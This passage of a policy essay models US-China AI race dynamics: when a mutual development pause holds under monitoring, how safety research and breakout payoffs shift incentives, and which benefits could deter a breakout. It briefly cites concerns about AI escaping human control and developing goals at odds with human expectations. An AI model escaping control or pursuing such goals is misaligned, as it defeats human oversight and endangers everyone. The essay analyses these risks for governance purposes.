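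The agreement therefore fails while it could still greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's simulations, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A mutual pause lowers this to 27% if it lasts 12 months, 7% if it lasts 24, and 2.3% if it lasts 36. These figures assume that the first country to complete its development ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is still 79%.

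Gan's date is very sensitive to the inputs, as the next table shows.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
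| The window for catching a breakout by the leader shrinks too | 12.4 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window is only 3.45 months, and cooperation can hold until month 31.8. From then on, so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up, and this version of the game no longer applies.

Monitoring could be cheap. According to Kokotajlo's interview, the first verification hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But the security risk may be a bigger problem than the expense. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. Gan leaves this risk out of the game. It could matter a great deal, because *Verification for International AI Governance*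 (2025) points out that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify each other's compliance.

Computing power might also grow more slowly than Gan assumes. Gan has it doubling every six months, or quadrupling every year, while Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power has grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, each doubling takes about 10.5 months instead of six, and cooperation might last for most of the 36-month pause. However, one company's growth is only a rough guide to a whole country's.

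Controlling new chips could also help. The secret programme in Gan's model speeds up because the follower's computing power keeps growing. Under Plan A, a programme that relied on hidden chips could not easily add more, so its catch-up time would fall more slowly, mainly through better training methods. A follower that diverted its declared data centres would have much more computing power, but inspectors would be more likely to notice.

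Gan also considers lengthening the catch-up time directly. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader lengthens it from 12 months to 14.9, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Plan A would give up some of the advantage of slower copying by publishing nearly all research, on the view that openness makes AI safer and cheating easier to see. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that covert projects could use 38% of the resulting progress in capabilities, compared with 7% if researchers worked in strict isolation.

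### Rivals that are nearly equal

The follower in the main example needs 12 months to close the gap with the leader because it starts six months behind and has little computing power. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the agreement could not start at the normal monitoring cost. The agreement could start at half that cost, because closing the gap would still take longer than the required 3.45 months.

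If the two countries also have equally capable AI, a secret advance immediately puts whichever one cheats ahead. If any lead is enough to win, then no amount of monitoring can deter cheating.

Gan therefore asks how large a lead would have to be to prove decisive. Suppose it takes as much progress as a country could make in 12 months at full speed from the start of the pause. Because research speed doubles every year, a country that breaks out in month d needs only

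12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months.

This gives a window of 12 months at the start, 7.0 after a year and 3.9 after two years. The window falls below the critical 6.89 months in month 12.4. If a lead of nine months' worth of progress is enough to make a breakout decisive, the agreement ends in month 5.7, and if six months' worth is enough, it can't start. If a breakout needs 18 months' worth, cooperation can hold until month 22.8.

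This is a difficulty for Plan A, which aims to let other companies and countries catch up with the frontier before the pause begins. That would prevent one company or government from monopolising AI, but it would also leave the United States and China as near equals when they start a five-year pause. Gan's dates do not apply directly to Plan A, because the modelled pause begins when AI can automate software engineering, well before the level at which Plan A would stop. Still, a pause between near equals would probably need much cheaper monitoring, a limit on computing power, or some other measure to last five years.

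Plan A's vulnerable data centres are one such way. If each country could count on its rival losing its new data centres after a breach, a cheat would have less computing power to continue with. But this works only once someone discovers the breach, and it is meant mainly for an open breakdown of the deal.

A temporary lead might also be worth less than Gan's game assumes. In the simulation described earlier, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader still finishes first. If only the finish matters, the follower's breakout isn't decisive. The game applies if the follower can use its temporary lead before the finish, for example to gain a military advantage.

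How long cooperation can hold also depends on how a race would divide control between the two countries. Gan's main example assumes equal shares, and cooperation can hold until month 18.9. If the leader would get 55%, the follower has less to gain by cooperating, and cooperation can hold only until month 10.8. If the follower would get 55%, cooperation can hold until month 25.7.

### Safer cooperation and a more dangerous race

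In the main example, the follower does less effective safety research than the leader during the pause. An agreement could instead require both countries to do the same amount and let inspectors check it. In the simulation, this lowers the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of 32%.

Applying the same proportional cut to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth about 2.6 to each country instead of 2.5. Breakout is still worth 3.2 because the safety commitment ends when someone cheats. Complying becomes more attractive, and both countries are willing to pay for more monitoring. The critical window shortens to 5.44 months, and cooperation can hold until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. Lowering the risk to 5% would extend this to month 29.2.

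Inspecting the safety research would raise the cost of monitoring, but the agreement still lasts longer if the increase is less than 27%. Gan thinks the increase could be small if the same inspections covered both the pause and the safety work.

A more dangerous race can weaken the agreement. The risk from racing is 40% in the game but 80% in Gan's simulation of the same scenario. At 80%, a country that discovers a breakout would not want to restart. Racing could recover half of the strategic control, worth 2, but the country would have only a 20% chance of surviving to enjoy it. The expected gain is therefore 0.4, which is less than the extra 0.6 that restarting costs. Its rival can cheat without expecting a response, so monitoring cannot deter it.

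Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so in this higher-risk case the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation can hold only from then until month 10.4. For the first six months, two governments could not rely on monitoring and the threat to restart, so they would need another reason to comply.

If development at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a race between the two countries carries a 28% chance. The threat to restart development is then credible from the first day, but cooperation is worth too little to justify much monitoring, so the agreement can hold for only 0.1 months, or for 5.3 months if monitoring costs half as much.

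### When breakout becomes more valuable

Gan keeps the payoffs fixed and varies only the response window. The same equations can show how much the breakout payoff could rise before the agreement failed, and whether benefits could offset the increase. Gan did not calculate the results below, which are illustrative, like the original inputs.

Suppose that both countries' response windows are 12 months, as they are at the start of the pause, and only the follower's breakout payoff rises. The most monitoring that both will pay for is still 0.0556, so the highest breakout payoff that the agreement can survive is

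1 + 1.5 × e^(12 × 0.0556) = 3.92.

This limit is only 22% above the original 3.2. Beyond it, deterring the follower would take more monitoring than the two sides can agree to pay for.

The leader could try to raise this limit by giving the follower a benefit after it has complied. Each unit it pays makes cooperation more valuable to the follower but less valuable to the leader, so the leader is willing to pay for less monitoring and becomes more tempted to break out itself. The largest transfer that still deters the leader is about 0.24. It increases the follower's gain from cooperation to 1.74 and reduces the leader's to 1.26, which lowers the maximum intensity of monitoring to 0.0466. The highest breakout payoff the agreement can survive is then

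1 + 1.74 × e^(12 × 0.0466) = 4.05.

The leader has given up almost a sixth of its gain from cooperation to raise the limit by 0.13.

A benefit that creates new surplus works much better. Suppose that access to jointly developed medicines is worth 0.3 to the follower and costs the leader nothing. The follower's gain from cooperation rises to 1.8, and it would pay for an intensity of up to 0.0667. By the follower's own test, the agreement could survive a breakout payoff of

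1 + 1.8 × e^(12 × 0.0667) = 5.0.

But the leader also has to pay for the monitoring, and its gain is still 1.5. It will not accept an intensity above 0.0556, so the limit for the agreement as a whole is

1 + 1.8 × e^(12 × 0.0556) = 4.5.

If the follower paid 0.15 of the leader's monitoring bill, they could afford more monitoring, which would raise the limit to about 4.75. For the limit to reach 5.0, the leader would also need an extra 0.3.

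| Benefit | Follower's gain from cooperation | Leader's gain from cooperation | Highest breakout payoff for the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.92 |
| Largest workable transfer from the leader | 1.74 | 1.26 | 4.05 |
| Matched safety research | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4.24 |
| New benefit of 0.3 for the follower | 1.8 | 1.5 | 4.51 |
| New benefit of 0.3 for each country | 1.8 | 1.8 | 5.01 |

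Matched safety research adds only about 0.1 to each country's gain, yet it raises the limit more than a transfer of 0.24. The research makes cooperation more attractive to the follower without giving the leader a reason to leave or to spend less on monitoring.

All these limits fall as the follower's window shrinks. The next table uses Gan's catch-up times and keeps the 12-month window for catching the leader.

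| Month of the pause | Limit with no benefit | Limit with the transfer | Limit with a new benefit of 0.3 for the follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.92 | 4.05 | 4.51 |
| 6 | 3.65 | 3.81 | 4.18 |
| 12 | 3.42 | 3.60 | 3.90 |
| 18 | 3.23 | 3.43 | 3.67 |
| 24 | 3.06 | 3.28 | 3.48 |

If the follower's breakout payoff stays at 3.2, the agreement without benefits fails in month 18.9, as in Gan's example. If the payoff grows by just 10% a year, it passes the limit between months 10 and 11.

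The transfer looks more useful here than it did at the start. With a constant breakout payoff of 3.2, it would keep the agreement going until around month 27 or 28. The transfer works because the leader's breakout remains easier to catch than the follower's, so the leader can give up part of its gain and still have enough reason to comply. If its window also shrank, the leader could give up less.

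The breakout payoff might also rise because AI has become more valuable to both countries, in which case the other payoffs change too. Suppose strategic control is worth 8 instead of 4. Breakout is then worth 6.4, far above the limits in the tables, but cooperation is worth 4.3 and a race 2.2. Each country now gains 2.1 by cooperating rather than racing, and will pay for more monitoring. The critical window lengthens to 8.9 months, and the agreement can hold until about month 10.8 instead of failing at once.

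Doubling the value of control again, to 16, shortens the critical window to about 7.4 months, and cooperation can hold until month 16 or 17. By then the temptation to break out is still growing relative to the gain from cooperation, but the unchanged cost of monitoring matters less because the two countries have so much at stake.

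## Does the danger of advanced AI reduce the temptation?

In Gan's game, each country multiplies what it hopes to win by its chance of surviving to enjoy it. A recipient considering a breakout can do the same. Suppose that frontier AI would be worth 100 to the recipient if all went well, and that a catastrophe, such as losing control of the system, would cost it 200. If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the breakout payoff is

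0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.

If the discount factor is 0.9 and nothing changes over time, a benefit of 4 a year matches that payoff, compared with 10 a year if there were no danger. At a risk of one in three, the payoff is zero and the recipient would stay out without any benefit.

Now suppose that researchers learn to control such systems better and the risk falls to 5%. The payoff rises to 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 85, and the recipient needs benefits of 8.5 a year to match it. Safety progress has more than doubled the temptation, although the AI is no more capable.

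The example assumes that staying out avoids the catastrophe altogether, which is true only if nobody else builds the same thing.

### A pause without payment

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest if the danger is great enough. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that pauses can still win, because it stops only long enough to make its AI safe. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that reduces each state's payoff by C. The 15% is a rough figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

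Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 82%, and its payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C). Roussel and colleagues don't consider payments, but their formula gives the size of the payment needed to keep a state from racing.

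| Cost of a catastrophe (C) | Payoff from pausing | Payoff from racing | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 1.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | None |

In general, a state will pause alongside its rival if

C ≥ (W / r) × (1 − e^(−r/σ)) × L − 1,

where r is the risk from racing, σ is the technological uncertainty (0.1 here) and L is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice.

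When C is above 1.6, each state will pause if it expects the other to pause. But if it expects the other to race, it will pause only when C is at least 8.9. Between those two values, a mutual pause and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other to pause. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also describe the race as a problem of trust. They argue that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, the race risks a great-power war and loss of control.

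A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier. If W is 0.7, the two thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about the technology also lowers them, because racing is then less likely to secure a win.

A state that is far behind is harder to deter. If the leader would win 90% of equal contests, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing while the leader pauses. The laggard joins the pause only if C is at least 3.7. The leader has little to gain from racing, so it will pause even against a racing rival once C reaches about 1. When C is between these values, the leader pauses and the laggard races, so a lagging recipient would still need a payment to pause.

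Safety progress raises these thresholds. If the risk from racing falls from 15% to 5%, two equal states need a C of at least 2.9 to pause together, instead of 1.6. Even 2.9 may be too low, because the model assumes that a state gains speed only by giving up safety, so a safer race is also a slower one. If the racing state kept its 82% chance of winning, the threshold would be 6.8.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that there is limited room for a moratorium now, but that this room may grow as states fear the technology more. Their game has only one round and ends when one state succeeds, so they cannot use it to tell whether a pause would last.

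### Two models from RAND

The think tank RAND has published two models of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster, riskier one. If either accelerates, both lose c when AGI arrives. Suppose arriving first is worth 100, arriving second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance of arriving first.

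| One country's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerate | Baseline | 66 | 56 |
| Baseline | Accelerate | 34 | 24 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 50 | 40 |

Accelerating alone adds 20 percentage points to a country's chance of gaining the extra 80, for an expected gain of 16. If c is less than 16, both countries accelerate, although both would do better at the baseline pace. If c is more than 16, neither wants to accelerate first, but each will still do so if it expects its rival to.

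A country never gains by holding back alone, however large the cost c is, because it bears that cost as soon as its rival accelerates. In Roussel and colleagues' model, however, a country can gain by holding back alone, because a careful state might still win and so prevent the catastrophe.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which each country earns some return from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. With c at 10, accelerating brings an extra 6 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country committed to one pace throughout will choose the baseline only if that pace earns it at least 0.67 more per round from ordinary AI. If the chance is 50%, the baseline has to earn it at least 6 more per round. A benefit for complying would count towards this amount, so a provider might have to increase the benefit ninefold as AGI came closer, even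 if the prize stayed the same size.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic. In its model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a preemptive strike, and each makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

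In Abraham and colleagues' model, repetition can support restraint, because patient countries value the returns from ordinary AI and can punish a rival that accelerates. In Root's model, repetition strengthens the incentive to compete. But in both models, a large enough danger to both countries can make restraint worthwhile.

### How much danger the agreement removes

The danger of an AI race gives states little reason to stay in an agreement that doesn't reduce it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, study agreements that rely on AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove how the chips have been used. They argue that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the chance of catastrophe, because a state that leaves gives up that reduction.

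In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the state that defects first wins with probability w, the agreement is stable when

1.5 × (1 − 0.1) × w < 1,

which means that w must be below 74%. At a risk of one in three or more, defecting never pays, even for a state that is certain to win. (Aarne and Petrie give a general formula that would put this limit at two in three, but it does not follow from their inequality.)

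They assume that the agreement removes all the danger. Suppose instead that the race carries a 30% risk and the agreement removes only part of it.

| Risk of catastrophe under the agreement | Chance of winning that would tempt a state to defect |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 20% | 76% |
| 30% | 67% |

Gan's matched safety research extends a pause for a similar reason.

Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes defecting more attractive than their model suggests. They also point out that a state with a large enough lead could give up some of it to work more safely. A recipient that expected such a lead might therefore be less afraid of breaking out.

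Safety research can also strengthen restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the model of two AI companies, separates the danger of racing from the speed of safety research. Suppose two equal companies' profits would grow about 10% a year if both raced, and safety research advances half as fast as AI could. If the companies advance only as fast as safety allows, their profits grow 5% a year. Racing adds 5 percentage points of growth, so restraint can last only if racing brings at least a 5% yearly chance of disaster.

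If the chance is 6%, the companies can sustain restraint. If a discovery halves it to 3%, they race. But if safety research also speeds up to 80% of the pace of AI, waiting for it reduces growth by only 2 points, and the companies can sustain restraint again. A discovery that makes a hasty programme safer therefore makes breaking out more tempting, while faster progress on safety reduces the growth lost by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh, who built the model, think it might also apply to the rivalry between the United States and China.

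### If a rival would build it anyway

A state that holds back may expect its rival to build the AI instead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) studies this kind of race when a catastrophe would strike both sides, whoever caused it. The table applies Tan's reasoning, and two variations on it, to the example of a prize of 100 and a catastrophic loss of 200. The temptation is the payoff from building minus the payoff from staying out.

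| Situation | Build | Stay out | Temptation | Temptation if a catastrophe costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would build; the risk is 20% | 40 | 0 | 40 | −320 |
| The rival builds if the state does not; the risk is 20% either way | 40 | −40 | 80 | 80 |
| The rival builds in any case; each programme has a separate 20% risk | −8 | −40 | 32 | −256 |
| The rival builds if the state does not; the state puts its own risk at 5% and the rival's at 20% | 85 | −40 | 125 | 395 |

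In the second row, the state faces the same danger whether it builds or waits, so the danger doesn't affect which choice is better. Even if a catastrophe means a loss of 2,000, building has an expected value of −320, which is still 80 better than waiting. Tan calls this the "suicide region" and expects that even a limited AI disaster would not stop such a race. Nuclear deterrence is different because a state that does not strike first can expect to avoid the war.

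Tan reaches a different conclusion from Abraham and colleagues largely because Tan's model starts with the race already under way, while Abraham and colleagues consider countries that choose before it begins, when both could still hold back. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could restore caution by showing a state that its rival is still years from success, which would put the state back in the first row. But Tan expects a final sprint once the rival gets close.

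An asymmetric bargain may be closer to the third row, because the provider keeps building whatever the recipient does. A breakout would add a second source of danger rather than replace the first, and with two programmes the risk of at least one catastrophe is 36%. The recipient therefore still has reason to stay out. However, if it thinks it could finish first and stop the provider's programme, the second row applies.

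The fourth row shows what Tan calls the "saviour premium". A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's can see breakout as a way of protecting everyone. The premium here is 15% of the 200 loss from a catastrophe, or 30. If the loss were 2,000, the premium would be 300, so greater danger makes such a state more eager to build. Tan finds this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A provider that asks others to stop while it continues makes a similar claim, which the recipient may not believe.

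Tan's remedies treat the two sides differently. Whoever deployed AI without a safety certificate could lose a deposit. To close the gap completely, the deposit would have to be worth twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan admits is impossible. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize. If the loser got a quarter of it, the temptation in the second row would fall from 80 to 40.

### How Washington and Beijing rate the danger

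These calculations depend on each government's estimate of the risk, and those estimates may differ. A provider that puts the risk at 20% would think a benefit of 4 a year was enough, while a recipient that puts it at 5% would want 8.5. The provider could try to convince the recipient that the danger is greater, but the recipient would know that the provider gains by persuading it. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risk, and list this among the limits of their model.

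Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously. They cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, President Biden's executive order that year, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence predates Trump's second term.

In September 2026, Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction, according to Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026). Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), a second-hand account, describes his administration as quietly split over whether to rein in AI and says he called the extinction warnings a "hoax". He sounded less certain in November, when he agreed to the "joint guardrails" with Xi. jacquesthibs also quotes him as saying superintelligence "may be too super". This is weak evidence of how much risk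 he sees, and his officials may see more.

Chinese officials have discussed loss of control in more detail. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that a government safety framework covered the problem in 2024 and expanded on it in a 2025 version. On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article may express only the journal's view, and it did not call for slowing down.

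In September, Beijing rejected American calls to slow AI development, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026). CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. A government with that view might worry about a catastrophe in general and still estimate the risk from its own programme at close to 5%.

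Rao also reports that China's minister of state security listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime. Such a threat from China's own AI would fall mainly on China's leaders and would not cancel out as a shared catastrophe does, so it could give them a reason for restraint. But according to ChinaTechNews, the authorities are also wary of closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos. If they consider those models the greater threat, they have a reason to build their own.

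## Which benefits could keep pace, and on what terms?

A provider may not be able to change how dangerous a recipient thinks AI is, but it can choose what to offer. Ideally, a benefit would grow as AI became more valuable, stop if the recipient broke out, be worth more to the recipient than what the provider gives up to supply it, and be useless for a breakout. None of the common candidates does well on all four criteria.

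| Benefit | Does it grow with AI? | Can the provider stop it? | Cost to the provider | Does it help a breakout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payments | No | Yes, except money already paid | Full value | A little, because money buys chips |
| Share of AI revenue | Yes | Yes, except money already paid | Full value, rising with AI | A little |
| Shares in AI companies | Yes, often ahead of revenue | Only if a third party holds them | Full value | A little, if the recipient can sell them |
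| Access to current models | Yes | At once | Often less than its value | Somewhat, by making the models easier to copy |
| Computing power | Only if the allotment grows | Yes for rented chips, no for delivered ones | High while chips are scarce | A lot |
| Older technology | Yes, with a delay | Future transfers only | Little money, but a smaller lead | A lot |
| Safety research | Somewhat | Hardly, after publication | Low | It makes a breakout safer |
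| Security guarantees | Only if the provider keeps updating them | Yes | Low until someone tests them | No |

### Money that grows with AI

Cash is the simplest benefit, because a state can tell at once whether it has arrived. But a fixed payment falls behind if the breakout payoff keeps rising. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen suggests that the United States could instead pay other states a percentage of the profits of an index of AI companies. This would be an *indexed benefit*, one that grows automatically with the value or capability of AI.

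Over the first eight months of 2026, a 1% share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue would have risen from $300 million to just over $1 billion a year. A share of profits might have grown much less, since a company can spend all its extra revenue on data centres. The US government owns neither the revenue nor the profits, and Justen notes that most of the gains may go to the companies and leave the government with little more than higher tax revenue. It would therefore need a new tax or the companies' consent to keep a promise of either share.

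Shares in the companies have one advantage over a share of revenue, because their price depends on expected profits and so responds to the same news that makes breakout look more attractive. At the valuation Anthropic was seeking before its listing, 1% of the company would be worth $15 billion to $20 billion. A breakout would also create a competitor and probably lower the share price, which would be a small penalty for a state that held shares. But a state that owned its shares outright could avoid the penalty by selling them just before it broke out.

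Revenue and share prices measure what customers and investors will pay, but a government may care more about strategic value, such as not being at another state's mercy. Suppose the earlier prize of 300 consists of 200 in commercial value and 100 in strategic value. The chance of success is still one half and the cost is still 50. The provider starts by paying the 10 a year that the recipient needs, and links the payment to AI's commercial value.

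| Lasting change | Breakout payoff | Benefit needed each year | Indexed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Commercial value halves | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Commercial value doubles | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Strategic value doubles | 150 | 15 | 10 |
| Both double | 250 | 25 | 20 |

The index tracks commercial changes perfectly here only because the strategic part of the payoff happens to equal the cost of the attempt. It does not track strategic changes at all. The provider could make up the shortfall with a larger share of revenue if the two kinds of value always rose together. Starting the benefit at 12.5 instead of 10 would bring it to 25 when both doubled. But a military breakthrough that brought in no revenue would not raise the benefit, however large the share.

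That gap could be very large. IAPS sets out an argument whose first premise is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. A dividend would do little to reassure a state that believed this, especially if the money came from the rival it feared.

### Models, chips and older technology

Model access comes closest to passing all four tests. It improves whenever the provider's models do, the provider can end it in a day, and serving one more country costs far less than training the model. Access to older models can grow in value just as fast. Justen suggests offering models one to three generations behind the frontier. If the value of frontier models grew 50% a year and each generation lasted a year, a model one generation old would be worth 67% as much as the newest, and a model three generations old would be worth 30% as much.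 The value of access at either delay would still grow 50% a year, because a constant delay reduces the benefit's value but not its growth rate.

A recipient may not want to rely on a benefit that another state can cut off. For example, if a guaranteed benefit of 10 a year is worth 100 today, a 20% chance each year that the provider will permanently end it, for reasons unrelated to the recipient's conduct, reduces its value to 36. The provider would then have to offer 28 a year to match a breakout worth 100. The American curbs on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that the risk of losing access is real.

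*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a technical remedy in which the provider would put a model on special chips that the recipient controls. The recipient could run the model privately but could not extract it or remove its safeguards, and the provider could not take it back.

This weakens deterrence somewhat, because a state that broke out would keep the model, but the loss may be modest. Suppose the provider shares a new model every year, worth 10 in its first year, and that each model's value halves every year after that. A recipient that broke out would keep a model with a remaining value of 18, so it would lose 82 instead of 100. The provider could restore the full deterrent by raising the yearly benefit from 10 to 12.2. Faster AI progress would make the old model outdated sooner and so reduce the loss of deterrence.

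Computing power is riskier to offer, because the chips that run a model can often train one too. Justen suggests giving access only to run existing models, or providing chips with built-in limits on training. A set number of chips, like a fixed payment, would fall behind the rising payoff from a breakout. A fixed share of the provider's own computing power would keep growing, but so would the help it gave to a breakout.

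The United States has already tried selling older technology to a rival. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) recounts that in August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and that by December it had approved the more capable H200. In January 2026, a new rule replaced the presumption that Washington would refuse such sales with a case-by-case review, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Washington did not ask China to restrain its AI development in exchange for the chips.

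Beijing was wary of the offer. In 2025 China's internet regulator repeatedly told companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, which covers an earlier decision to sell China a weaker chip, points out that the American hope of keeping China dependent on US technology clashes with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. In May 2026 an opinion piece in The Washington Times noted that policy restrictions on both sides were still blocking the trade.

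Sharing safety research would require few resources, but the research would be hard to withdraw. It can help a mutual pause last, but in an asymmetric bargain it also makes breakout more tempting, so the provider may have to increase the other benefits it offers at the same time.

### What existing proposals promise

Most proposals for sharing AI's benefits are not designed to match a breakout payoff. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) describes a "Windfall Trust" for all living people, which would direct a percentage of the returns from advanced AI towards globally beneficial outcomes. This would commit the provider to an indexed benefit. But if people in a country kept their share after its government broke out, the trust would give that government no reason to comply.

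Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*, as Justen describes it, proposes a coalition, probably led by the United States, whose members would regulate AI at home and prevent the spread of dangerous capabilities. In return, they would receive benefits that "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". Those burdens could be much smaller than the payoff from breakout, so a state with a strong AI industry might get enough to cover its compliance costs and still do better by leaving.

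A review of treaty proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), finds that the proposals often offer shared AI resources and joint research laboratories as inducements to states behind the frontier. One certification scheme would also require members to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, so the provider would have to give up some customers. The review cites Dennis and colleagues, who suggest that sharing technology may appeal to leading states that want a larger world market, in which case those states would give up less than it seems.

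*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that participating states train a frontier model on jointly bought computers. Users everywhere could then reach the model over the internet, or a licensed organisation in each state could receive the model itself, adapt it and run the service. Internet access would commit the operators only to continuing a service, which they could end. A state whose organisation received the model could keep it after a quarrel, and might use it in a breakout.

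Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends sorting countries into tiers for access to American chips, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. It also recommends that Washington use the chips as leverage. A provider could move a recipient up or down a tier without writing a new agreement, but a tier only gives the recipient access to a market, where it still has to pay for the chips.

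The largest imbalance arises if one government controls all frontier development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers a US national project that shares benefits to placate other states. It leaves for future research what recourse other states would have if a state with sole control of AI development broke an agreement.

### Sharing power

Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from power-sharing, which changes it. If the United States wanted China to stop developing extremely advanced AI, benefits alone might not be enough, because China could end up with nothing if the United States later broke the agreement. Power-sharing could include giving another state model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a veto over important decisions.

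Security guarantees fall in between. Justen's examples include protection under the American nuclear umbrella, better defences against missiles and bioweapons, and promises not to build AI with certain offensive abilities. An ally might value protection highly, but China would have less use for it because it would want protection from the United States itself. Even defensive technology needs regular updates, or attackers with newer AI may get past it.

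Control over chips might keep up with strategic value better. The work on flexible hardware guarantees describes a mutual veto, in which each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing power through a system of operating licences. The veto would still apply however capable the AI on those chips became. But a state might use its veto for blackmail in an unrelated dispute, and the veto would not constrain a rival that had built enough chips outside the system.

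Goldstein and Salib (*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, 2025) propose that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. If they shared control as well as costs, neither would fall behind the other. Joint ownership would therefore gain strategic value as the AI did, unlike a share of revenue. But it would require the United States to give up its lead.

### Second place and trade threats

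Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that puts it permanently in second place. They say Washington must therefore be ready to threaten to restrict trade in order to encourage a deal that binds both sides.

Chinese reactions to Amodei's call for a slowdown support the first claim. The call came with a request that Washington stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The Chinese policy observer Xiang Ligang complained that Amodei accepted the need for cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. The opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall,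 2026) recounts that a Chinese counterpart in Beijing replied "That did not end well for the Soviet Union" when the writer mentioned American and Soviet nuclear coordination.

In a forum post, alesziegler argues that neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a subordinate position in AI, so the realistic choices are a continuing race or an equal ceiling for both. Some American companies do not want parity. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. Parity may be the benefit China values most, but the United States is very reluctant to provide it.

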